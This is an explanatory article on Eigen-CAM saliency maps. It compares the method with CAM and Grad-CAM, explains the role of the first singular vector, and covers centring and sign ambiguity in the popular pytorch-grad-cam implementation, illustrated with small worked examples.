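# Eigen-CAM and principal-component saliency maps: what the first singular vector of a network's activations shows

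## What are class activation maps, and why build one without gradients?

A class activation map is a heatmap over an image that shows which regions contribute to an image classifier's score for one class, such as "dog" or "cat". Researchers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the animal in a photograph or on the grass behind it. *Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) proposed a similar-looking heatmap that uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the strongest pattern in the output of one network layer, then shows where in the image that pattern is strong. The method doesn't require the user to choose a class or the computer to calculate gradients, the derivatives that measure how much a score would change if an activation changed slightly. Older methods require one or both.

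### From image to score

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. The network slides each filter across the layer's input and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at every position. The resulting grid is called a channel, or feature map. Its values are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually then replaces every negative value with zero. Filters in early layers detect edges and corners, while those in late layers cover larger patches of the image and detect features such as ears, wheels or fur.

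These convolutional layers form the trunk of the network. The layers after them form the head, which turns features into one score per class. In older networks such as VGG-16, the head consists of several fully connected layers, in which a separate weight connects each input to each output. In *Network In Network* (2013), Lin, Chen and Yan replaced these layers with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its average over all positions. They argued that fully connected layers tend to overfit. An average also stays nearly the same when an object moves across the picture. Many later networks put a single linear layer after the pooling. For each class, it multiplies each channel's average by a weight and adds up the products (plus a constant, which can be ignored here). The sum is the class's logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and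 dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

Let A be the activation matrix of a layer for one image, with one row per spatial position and one column per channel. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14 × 14 grid of positions and 512 channels, so its A has 196 rows and 512 columns. Each row describes one patch of the image using all the channels, and each column is one channel's grid of activations flattened into a list.

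A small example with invented numbers makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a layer has only four positions and two channels, and the photograph shows a dog at the top left and a cat at the bottom left. Channel 1 is high mostly for dog-like features and channel 2 mostly for cat-like ones. The linear layer's weights are (3, −2) for "dog" and (−1, 3) for "cat".

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | CAM for "dog" | CAM for "cat" |
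|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 1 | 16 | −3 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 5 | −10 | 15 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both channels average 2. The logit for "dog" is 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2, and the logit for "cat" is −1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 4. The softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.88, so the network predicts "cat".

### CAM and Grad-CAM

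The last two columns of the table are class activation maps in the original sense. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that pooling and weighting are both linear, so their order does not matter. The network averages each channel first and then combines the averages. One can just as well combine the channels at every position first, with the same weights, and average afterwards. With w for the class's row of weights, the combined map is

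CAM = A w

and its average over positions is exactly the logit, as the bottom row of the table confirms. (Zhou and colleagues write a sum where others write an average, which changes only the scale.) CAM thus splits the score into one contribution per position. The top left adds 16 to the total for "dog" and the bottom left takes 10 away. To display the map, one enlarges it to the size of the image and colours it.

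The two maps in the table peak at different corners, although they come from the same image and the same A. Maps that change with the class being explained are called class-discriminative. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" is bright on the round upper part and the map for "palace" is bright on the flat part below. By contrast, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to the pixels, gave nearly identical images for a cat and a dog in the same picture.

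CAM only works on networks whose head is average pooling followed by one linear layer, because otherwise there is no single weight per channel to use. For networks with other heads, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with this simpler head and retrained, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Grad-CAM gets its channel weights from gradients instead, and so works on the network as it stands. The user picks a class. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, then gives the derivative of that class's logit with respect to every entry of A. These derivatives form a matrix of the same shape as A. Averaging each of its columns over the positions leaves one number per channel, and with α for the list of those numbers, the map is

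Grad-CAM = ReLU(A α).

The ReLU at the end removes positions with a negative total, which Selvaraju and colleagues expect to belong to other classes. When they left it out, the map failed to locate the object in about 75% of test images, up from about 60%. The score can be any differentiable output, not just a classifier's, and they also drew maps for the words of a caption and for answers to questions about a picture.

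For a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the two methods agree. Write N for the number of positions, Aᵢₖ for the activation of channel k at position i, and wₖ for the class's weight on channel k. The logit is

s = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢₖ

and its derivative with respect to any one entry Aᵢₖ is wₖ/N. The position i has dropped out, so every entry in a column has the same derivative, and averaging the column changes nothing. Hence α = w/N, and Grad-CAM equals ReLU(A w)/N. Since software rescales a heatmap before displaying it, the factor 1/N has no visible effect, and the final ReLU is the only difference left. In the example, the gradients for "dog" are 0.75 and −0.5, and the Grad-CAM map is 4, 1, 0, 0: the CAM column divided by four, with its negative entries set to zero. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional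 neural networks*, give the same derivation and point out that it covers three widely used families of networks, ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet.

With other heads, averaging the gradients can distort the map. Suppose the head had no pooling and gave channel 1 a separate weight at each position: +1 at the top left, −1 at the top right and zero below. Channel 1 would then add 6 − 2 = 4 to the logit, but its four gradients would average to zero, so it would contribute nothing to the Grad-CAM map. Draelos and Carin conclude that Grad-CAM can highlight places that did not raise the score and miss places that did.

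### A direction that comes from the activations alone

CAM and Grad-CAM have the same form. Each multiplies A by a list of channel weights, and each takes the list from the head, by reading the weights directly or by differentiating through them. If nobody names a class, the list has to come from somewhere else, and the singular value decomposition offers one that depends on A and nothing more. It writes any matrix as a product of three:

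A = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length one in channel space, so each gives a set of weights for combining the channels. The columns of U are patterns over the positions, also perpendicular and of length one. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Multiplying A by the first column of V gives the first column of U scaled by σ₁, and the same holds for each later pair of columns and its singular value.

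Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, explains the geometry in two dimensions, where the vectors of length one form a circle. Multiplying each of them by a matrix turns the circle into an ellipse. The vector that lands on the end of the ellipse's long axis is the first singular vector, v1, and σ₁ is the distance from the centre to that end. For an activation matrix A, each vector of length one is a way of weighting the channels, and multiplying A by it gives a map over the image. The Eigen-CAM map is A v1, which has the largest sum of squares of all these maps.

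Principal component analysis, named in the full title of the Eigen-CAM paper, is closely related but has one more step. It first subtracts each column's average, which is called centring, and then finds the strongest direction. In the example both averages are 2, so centring would turn the top-left row (6, 1) into (4, −1). The decomposition would then measure how far the rows lie from their average, which is what statisticians mean by variation, rather than how far they lie from zero. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, stress that the two procedures are not equivalent in general and that tutorials often skip this point. They tried both on a classic table of four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers. After they shifted and rotated the results to match as closely as possible, the overall shapes looked very similar, but most individual points were still in different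 places. The equations in *Eigen-CAM* contain no centring step, although its text refers to principal components and the direction of maximum variation.

### The case against gradients

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin divide a network into a trunk, which learns features, and a head, which learns the boundaries between classes. Either can be wrong while the other is right. In one of their examples, VGG-16 gave a photograph a probability of 0.543 for "dogsled" and 0.133 for "collie", but the Eigen-CAM map covered the features of a collie. They take this as a sign that the trunk had extracted the dog's features correctly and the head had misclassified them. They argue that methods that propagate a score backwards "implicitly assume that the CNN model is 100% accurate", and give wrong or distorted maps whenever the classification is wrong.

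That complaint is overstated, because Grad-CAM needs a class but not a correct prediction. In the table, the network predicts "cat", but one can still compute the map for "dog". For images that VGG-16 misclassified, Selvaraju and colleagues drew one map for the predicted class and another for the correct one. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and the Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals. The complaint is stronger when nobody knows the correct class and a program explains the top prediction, since a wrong prediction then produces a map for the wrong class. Whether that is a failure or the desired result depends on the purpose of the map.

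Bany Muhammad and Yeasin also object that gradients are "noisy by nature". They don't measure the noise, and how much there can be depends on the network's head. With average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is w/N, as shown above. For each channel and class, this is the same number for every image, so it has no noise. The objection can apply to VGG-16 or AlexNet, whose heads have several layers with ReLUs between them, and to any network when the user chooses an earlier layer. It is strongest for gradients that go all the way back to the pixels, whose maps, as Draelos and Carin remark, tend to look like white noise.

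They also say that Grad-CAM uses only positive gradients, but this is a misreading. Grad-CAM applies the ReLU to the finished sum, not to the gradients, so negative channel weights still affect the map. In the example, the −2 for "dog" pushes the cat's corner below zero. They are right that large gradients produce large weights even when several channels carry the same information, but this is hardly a fault where the head is linear. Two duplicate channels both add to the logit, so a map that accounts for the logit ought to count both. Eigen-CAM's clear advantage is convenience, since it needs only one pass of the image through the trunk, with no backward pass and no retraining.

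A map computed without the head needs some other justification as an explanation. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin suppose that training preserves the relevant features of an image through all the layers and smooths the irrelevant ones away. The features left at the last convolutional layer would then be mostly relevant, and the relevant ones would lie along the direction of greatest variation, which they identify with v1. They do not prove this. Training may well suppress features that no class needs, but the size of a feature in A does not determine the weight that the head gives it. In the four-position example, the network's answer is "cat" even though the largest activation belongs to the dog.

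## How is an Eigen-CAM map computed?

The computation is short. It needs a trained network, one image and one convolutional layer:

1. Pass the image through the network and store the output of the chosen layer.
2. Reshape that output into the activation matrix A.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ and take v1, the first column of V.
4. Multiply A by v1, which gives one number per position.
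5. Arrange these numbers on the layer's grid again.
6. Rescale them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 (or 255).
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin use the last convolutional layer. Most people who run the method today use pytorch-grad-cam, a library by Jacob Gildenblat and contributors, which lets the user choose the layer. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the library's page on the Python package index PyPI, suggests the final block for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and the last layer of the trunk for VGG. In VGG-16 that last layer is a pooling step, which shrinks the 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7. Two people who both report "Eigen-CAM on VGG-16" may therefore have decomposed different matrices, one with 196 rows and the other with 49. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell spans 16 pixels in the finer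 grid and 32 in the coarser one. The smooth outlines of the finished heatmap come from interpolation in step 7 and do not show where inside a cell a feature lies.

Eigen-CAM also works on vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Most of these models add one extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. The user gives the library a function that drops the extra token and puts the others back on a grid, and the remaining steps are the same.

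Rescaling discards the overall size of the activations. If every entry of A were ten times larger, v1 would stay the same and the map's values would be ten times larger, but step 6 would produce the same heatmap. Every heatmap therefore reaches full brightness somewhere, even for an image that hardly activates the layer, so comparing brightness between different images' maps is meaningless.

The equations in *Eigen-CAM* describe the process more loosely. The first gives the layer's output as WᵀI, where I is the image and W is a single matrix that combines the weights of all the layers so far. This is shorthand, since if it were literally true, negating every pixel value would negate every activation, which cannot happen after a ReLU. For a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, the output for a particular image can be written as a matrix times that image plus a constant, because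 the image determines which ReLUs let their input through. A different image generally needs a different matrix. The shorthand doesn't affect the method, which decomposes the stored output and never uses W.

The equations also omit the step that reshapes the activations into the matrix A. The orientation matters because, if channels were rows and positions were columns, A v1 would have one entry per channel and could not be displayed as an image.

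### The same map from the left singular vector

Some descriptions of Eigen-CAM never mention v1. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, define the map as u1, the first column of U, reshaped into an image. This is the same map. Since the columns of V are perpendicular and of length one, Vᵀv1 is a 1 followed by zeros, so

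A v1 = UΣVᵀv1 = σ₁ u1.

The factor σ₁ is positive, and rescaling removes it.

The identity can also reduce computation. Since AAᵀ = UΣΣᵀUᵀ, u1 is the eigenvector of AAᵀ with the largest eigenvalue. This matrix has one row and one column per position. The last block of ResNet-50 has 49 positions and 2,048 channels, so one can get the map from a 49 × 49 matrix without computing a direction in the 2,048-dimensional channel space.

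### Why the most popular code centres first

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin decompose A without centring it, but the code that most people run centres it first. AiTLAS, a toolbox for analysing satellite images, includes a version of the pytorch-grad-cam function that reshapes the activations as in step 2, subtracts each channel's average over the positions, and then computes the decomposition and the projection. According to a comment in the code, centring seems to be important because "otherwise the image returned is negative".

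This version has spread under the name Eigen-CAM. Datature's *Understanding Your YOLOv8 model with Eigen-CAM*, a tutorial for a popular object detector, contains the same lines of code with the same comment, and its reference list labels pytorch-grad-cam the "Original Eigen-CAM Implementation".

The problem described in the comment is real and follows from two facts about the decomposition. The first is that a singular vector's sign is arbitrary. If v1 is a direction with the largest sum of squared projections, so is −v1, since squaring removes the sign. Replacing v1 with −v1 and u1 with −u1 also leaves the product UΣVᵀ unchanged, so software can return either version.

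The other fact is that if A has no negative entries, as after a ReLU, at least one of the best directions has none either. Replacing each entry of a direction v of length one with its absolute value leaves its length unchanged and changes the projection of row i from Σₖ Aᵢₖvₖ to Σₖ Aᵢₖ|vₖ|. Since no Aᵢₖ is negative, the projection can't shrink in size, and neither can the sum of squares. So if v was a best direction, the new vector is one too. (This is a case of the Perron–Frobenius theorem for non-negative matrices.) If σ₁ is larger than σ₂, the best direction is unique apart from its sign. The software must then return either a v1 with no negative entries or the negative of that vector, so the map A v1 is either nowhere negative or nowhere positive.

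The sign of the first vector depends on the routine. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) decomposed a table of wine, beer and liquor consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries. All its entries are positive, yet the standard MATLAB routine returned a first vector with only negative entries. They report that this happens with every all-positive matrix because of how the routine uses LAPACK, a widely used linear algebra library. NumPy, the Python package that does the decomposition in pytorch-grad-cam, also calls LAPACK. Whoever wrote the comment had probably run into the same behaviour.

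A negative map is hard to repair because the rest of the library discards negative values. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, hosts a copy of the library's Eigen-CAM class, *eigen_cam.py*. This short file turns gradients off and returns the projection. The shared base class, of which Hugging Face also hosts a slightly edited copy, then replaces every negative value with zero before rescaling and enlarging the map. A map with no positive values becomes zero everywhere, so the user sees a blank heatmap.

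Centring prevents the blank heatmap but leaves the map's sign arbitrary. After centring, every column of the matrix adds up to zero, and so does any weighted sum of the columns, including the map. Unless the map is zero everywhere, it therefore has both positive and negative values, and the positive ones remain when the base class removes the negatives. The sign now determines which part of the map is kept.

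For non-negative activations, leaving A uncentred and flipping the map if its values sum to less than zero would have been a simpler fix that kept the method as published. There is still a case for centring, because a channel with the same value at every position contains no information about location but adds to the sum of squares and can pull v1 towards itself. Centring sets such a channel to zero, but it also changes the direction that the decomposition finds, so it creates a different method rather than correcting the original.

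The argument about signs also fails when the activations can be negative. They can be negative in a layer read before its ReLU, and in the layer that the library's page recommends for vision transformers, a normalisation step whose output has both signs. Even an uncentred map can then mix positive and negative values.

### A photograph of grass and a bird

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, one for grass and one for birds. Grass fills the first two positions, a bird fills the third, and the fourth is empty. The rows of A are then (3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0).

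Without centring, AᵀA has 18 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the columns of V and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. The largest eigenvalue is 18, so v1 = (1, 0) and σ₁ = √18 ≈ 4.24. The map A v1 is (3, 3, 0, 0), which highlights the grass and gives the bird the same value as the empty corner. If the software returned (−1, 0) instead, the map would be (−3, −3, 0, 0). Rescaling that directly would give (0, 0, 1, 1), an inverted picture with the bird and the empty corner bright. Removing the negatives first, as the library's base class does, would give zeros everywhere.

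With centring, one first subtracts the channel averages, 1.5 for grass and 0.5 for birds. The rows become (1.5, −0.5), (1.5, −0.5), (−1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). The grass channel now has a sum of squares of 9, the bird channel has 3, and the products of the two channels add up to −3. The matrix to decompose is therefore

| | Grass | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| **Grass** | 9 | −3 |
| **Bird** | −3 | 3 |

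Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 12λ + 18 = 0, so the larger is 6 + √18 ≈ 10.24. The corresponding eigenvector is v1 ≈ (0.92, −0.38). The bird channel now has a negative weight because birds occur only where grass is missing in this image. Projecting the centred rows onto v1 gives (1.58, 1.58, −1.96, −1.19). The opposite vector, (−0.92, 0.38), is equally valid and gives the same numbers with their signs reversed.

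| Position | Uncentred map | Centred map | Centred, as displayed | Opposite sign, as displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 0 | −1.96 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | −1.19 | 0 | 0.61 |

The last two columns show the heatmap a user would see after the library removes the negative values and rescales the rest. With one sign, the heatmap covers the grass, and the user concludes that the network has picked up the background. With the other, it covers the bird, but an empty corner also appears at 61% of full brightness. The corner contains no features. It lights up because it has less grass than the average position, which on a centred map has the same sign as a bird.

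In the library, averaging over layers can combine maps with opposite signs, because each layer's sign is arbitrary. Users who are unsure which layer to choose can pass several. The base class then sets negative values in each layer's map to zero, rescales each map, averages them and rescales the average. If two layers had the activations in the example but the software returned opposite signs for them, the average would be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.30), which the final rescaling turns into (1, 1, 1, 0). Grass and bird would appear equally bright, although neither layer's map showed both.

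It is not always clear from a published description which version the researchers ran. Arrighi and colleagues write the decomposition without centring, but they made their maps with pytorch-grad-cam. Unless they changed its code, they evaluated the positive half of a centred map. The differences between the table's columns show how much that map can differ from the one in their formula.

### Choosing a sign

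The arbitrary sign is more of a nuisance because it can change from one computation to the next. A deterministic routine on one machine should give the same sign for the same matrix each time, but small changes can flip it. Bro and colleagues compared two MATLAB routines on one small matrix and got opposite signs for three of the four pairs of vectors. One of the routines starts from random numbers, so its signs can differ even between runs on the same data. *SVD-ViT* (2026), which builds singular vectors into a vision transformer, lists rounding errors in parallel computation as another cause.

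In another test, Bro and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 photographs at random from a set of 265 face images and decomposed each sample. The second component sometimes flipped sign between runs, so that it looked like a photographic negative, and the third did so occasionally. They report no such flips for the first component. This fits the argument above, since pixel brightness is never negative and the entries of the first vector of such data therefore all share one sign.

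Their remedy is to point each singular vector the same way as most of the data. For v1, one projects every row aᵢ of the matrix onto it, squares each projection, gives the square the sign the projection had, and adds up the results:

S = Σᵢ sign(aᵢ·v1) (aᵢ·v1)²

If S is negative, v1 should be flipped; if it is positive, v1 already points the right way. The same test is applied to u1, using the columns of the matrix. The two vectors have to flip together, so if their sums have opposite signs, the sign of the sum with the larger absolute value is used for both. If the signed values were compared instead, the positive sum would always be chosen and the software's original sign would always be kept. *Erratum* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2008) corrected an error in this step of the journal version of the algorithm.

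On the uncentred grass-and-bird matrix, v1 = (1, 0) and both sums are 18, so the rule makes the map show the grass whichever sign the software returned. On the centred matrix, v1 = (0.92, −0.38) and the two sums disagree. The rows give 2.49 + 2.49 − 3.84 − 1.43 = −0.29, which slightly favours flipping v1 and showing the bird. The columns give 8.74 − 1.50 = 7.24, which strongly favours keeping v1 and showing the grass. The column sum outweighs the row sum, so v1 is kept and the map shows the grass. Bro and colleagues warn that after centring, the data can point almost equally in both directions, which leaves one of the two sums with a nearly arbitrary sign.

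Simpler rules choose the sign that makes a vector's largest entry by absolute value positive. If the vector is v1, the grass comes out positive, because 0.92 is larger than 0.38. If it is the map itself, the bird comes out positive, because 1.96 is larger than 1.58. Chung and Ying (2025) use the second kind of rule in *Seg-Eigen-CAM*, their variant for image segmentation.

| Rule | Uncentred map shows | Centred map shows |
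|---|---|---|
| Largest entry of v1 is positive | Grass | Grass |
| Largest entry of the map is positive | Grass | Bird and empty corner |
| Bro and colleagues, rows only | Grass | Bird and empty corner |
| Bro and colleagues, rows and columns | Grass | Grass |

All four rules make the output repeatable, and they all agree on uncentred, non-negative activations. They don't all agree on centred activations, and nothing in A shows which is right. Centring has turned the map into a scale with grass at one end and the bird at the other. Ensuring that the object is at the bright end requires other information, such as the class scores or an outline of the object.

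Another function in pytorch-grad-cam avoids the choice by taking the absolute value of the centred map. It is meant to mark regions worth testing in a different method, which switches channels off. In the example, the absolute values are 1.58, 1.58, 1.96 and 1.19, which rescale to 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0. The function keeps everything above 0.01, so it would mark the grass and the bird and leave out the empty corner. This suits its purpose, but the user can no longer see that grass and bird lie at opposite ends of the scale.

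### How long it takes

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin mention the extra computation that backpropagation requires, but they give no timings. Counting operations suggests that Eigen-CAM saves little by avoiding it. In VGG-16, Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM both need one forward pass, which takes about 15 billion multiplications. Grad-CAM must then carry gradients from the class score back through the fully connected layers to the last convolutional layer, which takes roughly 120 million more, less than 1% of the forward pass. An implementation that carries the gradients all the way back to the first layer, as pytorch-grad-cam normally does, does far more computation than Grad-CAM needs.

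Eigen-CAM requires a singular value decomposition. The library uses NumPy to compute the complete matrices U and V, although it needs only one column of V. For the last block of ResNet-50, V is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. Power iteration finds v1 with less computation. It starts with any vector that has only positive entries and repeatedly multiplies it by A and then by Aᵀ. Every round strengthens the direction with the largest singular value relative to the others. In the uncentred example, the vector (1, 1) becomes (18, 4), then (324, 16), then (5832, 64), so after three rounds the bird's weight is about 1% of the grass's. One round on the 196 × 512 matrix of VGG-16 takes about 200,000 multiplications. For non-negative activations, this method also removes the sign ambiguity, because multiplying a positive vector by non-negative matrices never produces a negative entry.

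The measured difference in speed is also small. On elbow X-rays with an Inception-v3 network, Eigen-CAM took about 0.44 seconds per image and Grad-CAM about 0.55. These times depend heavily on the hardware and code. For example, *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports 0.028 seconds for Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, about a twentieth of its time in the X-ray test. Both methods are fast compared with those that, like Score-CAM, run the network many times on altered copies of the image. Score-CAM was the slowest single method in *Fusion-CAM*, at about 4 seconds per image.

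## What does the first singular vector of the activations capture?

Each row of A lists the channel values for one patch of the image. The first singular vector v1 is the single list that best approximates all the rows when scaled by a separate multiplier for each patch. The Eigen-CAM map consists of these multipliers.

To see why, take any direction v of length one. It splits a row aᵢ into a part along v, of length aᵢ·v, and a perpendicular remainder rᵢ. By Pythagoras' theorem,

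|aᵢ|² = (aᵢ·v)² + |rᵢ|².

Summed over all positions, the left side is the sum of the squared entries of A, which doesn't depend on v. So if changing v increases the sum of squared projections, it decreases the sum of squared remainders by the same amount. Since v1 gives the largest sum of squared projections, it leaves the smallest sum of squared remainders. The matrix A v1v1ᵀ is therefore closer to A than any other matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single vector. Textbooks call it the best rank-one approximation of A.

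The share of A that v1 captures is

σ1² / Σₖ σₖ².

In the photograph of grass and a bird, the squared activations add up to 22, and the uncentred v1 captures 18 of that, or 82%. The approximation reproduces the grass exactly and replaces the bird with zeros. A heatmap doesn't show this share, so users have to compute it separately to know how much the heatmap leaves out.

The decomposition does not use the positions of the patches. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) points out that shuffling the rows of such a matrix does not affect its factorization. So if an Eigen-CAM map shows a compact shape, that is because neighbouring patches have similar activations.

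### Strength or contrast

Centring changes the meaning of v1, and a short identity shows how. Let m be the average row of A and cᵢ = aᵢ − m the centred rows. For any direction v,

Σᵢ (aᵢ·v)² = N(m·v)² + Σᵢ (cᵢ·v)².

The cross terms vanish because the centred rows sum to zero. Without centring, v1 maximises the whole right side, whereas centring the activations first leaves only the last sum to maximise.

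If the patches share a strong pattern, the term N(m·v)² dominates and the uncentred v1 lies close to the direction of m. It then weights each channel roughly by its average, so the map resembles a simple measure of activation strength, such as the sum of all channels at each position. Centring removes the shared pattern, so the centred v1 is the direction in which the patches differ most.

In the four-position example with a dog at the top left and a cat at the bottom left, v1 = (0.89, 0.45) without centring, so both channels have positive weights. With centring, v1 = (0.89, −0.45), so dog and cat features have weights of opposite sign.

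| Position | Sum of channels | Uncentred map | Centred map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (dog) | 7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Top right | 3 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left (cat) | 5 | 2.2 | −3.1 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.4 | −1.3 |

The uncentred map roughly follows the sum of the channels, although it gives more weight to the dog. In the centred map, the dog and the cat are at opposite ends of the range of values.

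Centring works especially well when an image contains only two kinds of patch. Suppose a fraction p of the patches belong to an object and all have the row a, while the rest are background and all have the row b. The average row is pa + (1 − p)b, so each centred object row is (1 − p)(a − b) and each centred background row is −p(a − b). These rows all lie along a − b, so v1 does too. If d is the length of a − b, the map is (1 − p)d on the object and −pd on the background, or the same values with both signs flipped. Either way, a threshold at zero separates the object from the background exactly. The smaller region has the larger absolute value, so a rule that makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive will show the object if it covers less than half the image.

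With more than two kinds of patch, the first singular vector depends on both the size of each region and the strength of its activation. If each region activates its own channel, a region of n patches with activation s adds ns² to the uncentred sum of squares, and the vector aligns with the channel of the region that adds the most. The grass contributes 2 × 3² = 18 and the bird 1 × 2² = 4. A region with half the activation needs four times the area to contribute as much. With centring, two kinds of patch give a sum of Np(1 − p)d², where N is the number of patches, p is the fraction in one region and d is the distance between the two activation vectors. For a given N and d, this is largest when each region covers half the image.

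The framing of a photograph can change which channel ranks first in a principal component analysis. *DINO-Tok* (2025) examined the features of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Channel 755 ranked first in 99.8% of ImageNet's photographs of rulers. In one of these photographs, it still ranked first in crops that kept the ruler and enough of its surroundings, but channel 616 ranked first in a crop around an eye, and channel 219 in a crop around a finger.

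The singular vectors are computed without class weights or class scores. To find the directions that most affect a prediction, Graziani (2023) therefore re-ranks a layer's singular vectors using gradients as well as activations.

### When two patterns are nearly equal

If σ1 and σ2 are close, a small change in the activations can change the map completely. If the bird's activation is b instead of 2, then without centring the bird contributes b² and the grass still contributes 18. So v1 points at the grass channel when b is below √18 ≈ 4.24 and at the bird channel when b is above it.

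| Bird activation | Uncentred map (grass, grass, bird, empty) | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 82% |
| 4.2 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 51% |
| 4.3 | 0, 0, 4.3, 0 | 51% |
| 6 | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 67% |

Between 4.2 and 4.3, the network's output hardly changes, but the heatmap moves from the grass to the bird. At exactly √18, every direction between the two channels captures the same amount, so which one the software returns is arbitrary.

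The jump is this abrupt only because no patch activates both channels. If the products of the two channels summed to 1 across patches instead of 0, v1 would turn gradually. It would be (0.92, 0.38) when the bird channel's sum of squares is 16 and (0.38, 0.92) when it is 20. The change would still be fast, since increasing the bird channel's sum of squares by a quarter swaps the two weights.

In this example, centring removes the jump. Subtracting the averages makes the two channels negatively correlated for every positive b, so the two largest singular values are never equal. The weights shift gradually from grass to bird, while grass and bird stay at opposite ends of the scale. Centring doesn't rule out such ties in general, since an image can contain two equally strong contrasts.

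A low captured share can be a sign that the map is unstable, because the share can't be much above half when the first two components are nearly tied. But it doesn't prove instability, since the rest may be spread over many small components. The gap between σ1² and σ2² is a more direct measure of stability.

### Why the map often falls on the main object

The first component often corresponds to objects in the image, even though its mathematical definition doesn't refer to them. The most thorough early test is by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming*. They took a set of photographs that share one kind of object, such as aeroplanes, and passed them through VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They stacked the last convolutional layer's activations for all the photographs into one matrix, subtracted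 the average row, and projected every patch onto the first principal component. They treated patches with positive values as the object and drew a box around the largest connected positive region in each photograph.

A box was correct if its intersection over union with the annotated box (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) exceeded 0.5. For comparison, Wei and colleagues ran their earlier method SCDA, which measures only activation strength by adding up all the channels in a single photograph and keeping the patches above the average.

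| Photographs | First component over the set | Summed activations, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Object Discovery (usually one object each) | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 (often several objects) | 46.9% | 29.5% |
| Six categories outside the network's training | 69.1% | 37.8% |

Activation strength alone does nearly as well as Eigen-CAM on photographs of a single object. This suggests that Eigen-CAM succeeds on such pictures because a network trained to recognise objects responds more strongly to them than to their surroundings, so the object dominates the sum of squared activations. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle and make it large.

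Using a set of images matters more in crowded scenes. Many of the photographs of wheelchairs and rakes also show people, but the shared object differs from the background more consistently across photographs than people do, and the component mostly marked the wheelchairs and rakes. An Eigen-CAM map lacks this information because it uses only one image. Even with a set, the results on PASCAL VOC ranged from 80.5% for cats to 7.2% for people.

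Sharing one direction also lets Wei and colleagues identify a photograph without the common object, because none of its patches has a positive value. This can't happen in a map centred on one image. Their reason for treating positive values as the object is weaker. They argue that because the component comes from all the images, its positive side must show what the images have in common, but the opposite vector comes from the same images and is equally valid.

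Later work found a similar pattern in vision transformers trained without labels. *DINOv2* (2023) computed the principal components of patch features from several images together and kept only the patches with positive values on the first component. This separated the main object from the background and traced its boundary well. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) used the same method to remove the background from X-ray, CT and MRI scans, but noted that the task is easier there because scans vary less than ordinary photographs.

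These results fit the two-patch calculation. If object patches resemble one another and background patches do too, the strongest contrast is between the two groups, and a threshold of zero separates them. But the component doesn't indicate which group is the object. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) keeps the side that agrees with a mask based on the transformer's attention, the weights with which it combines patches. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) puts the threshold at the median, which assigns about half the patches to the foreground regardless of object size. It then repeats the analysis on the foreground patches because the resulting masks cut across objects less often.

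Published pictures of principal components can also look better than a typical first attempt. *DINOv3* (2025) maps the first three components to red, green and blue. There are eight ways to choose the three signs and six ways to assign the colours, and the paper shows the most visually compelling of the 48 combinations.

### Large backgrounds, several objects and early layers

The same calculations predict that the map will miss a small object when a large, uniform background outweighs it, as the grass does. Collins and colleagues found that, in sets of similar photographs, a single component usually covered the whole object, but they warn that it may highlight the background instead.

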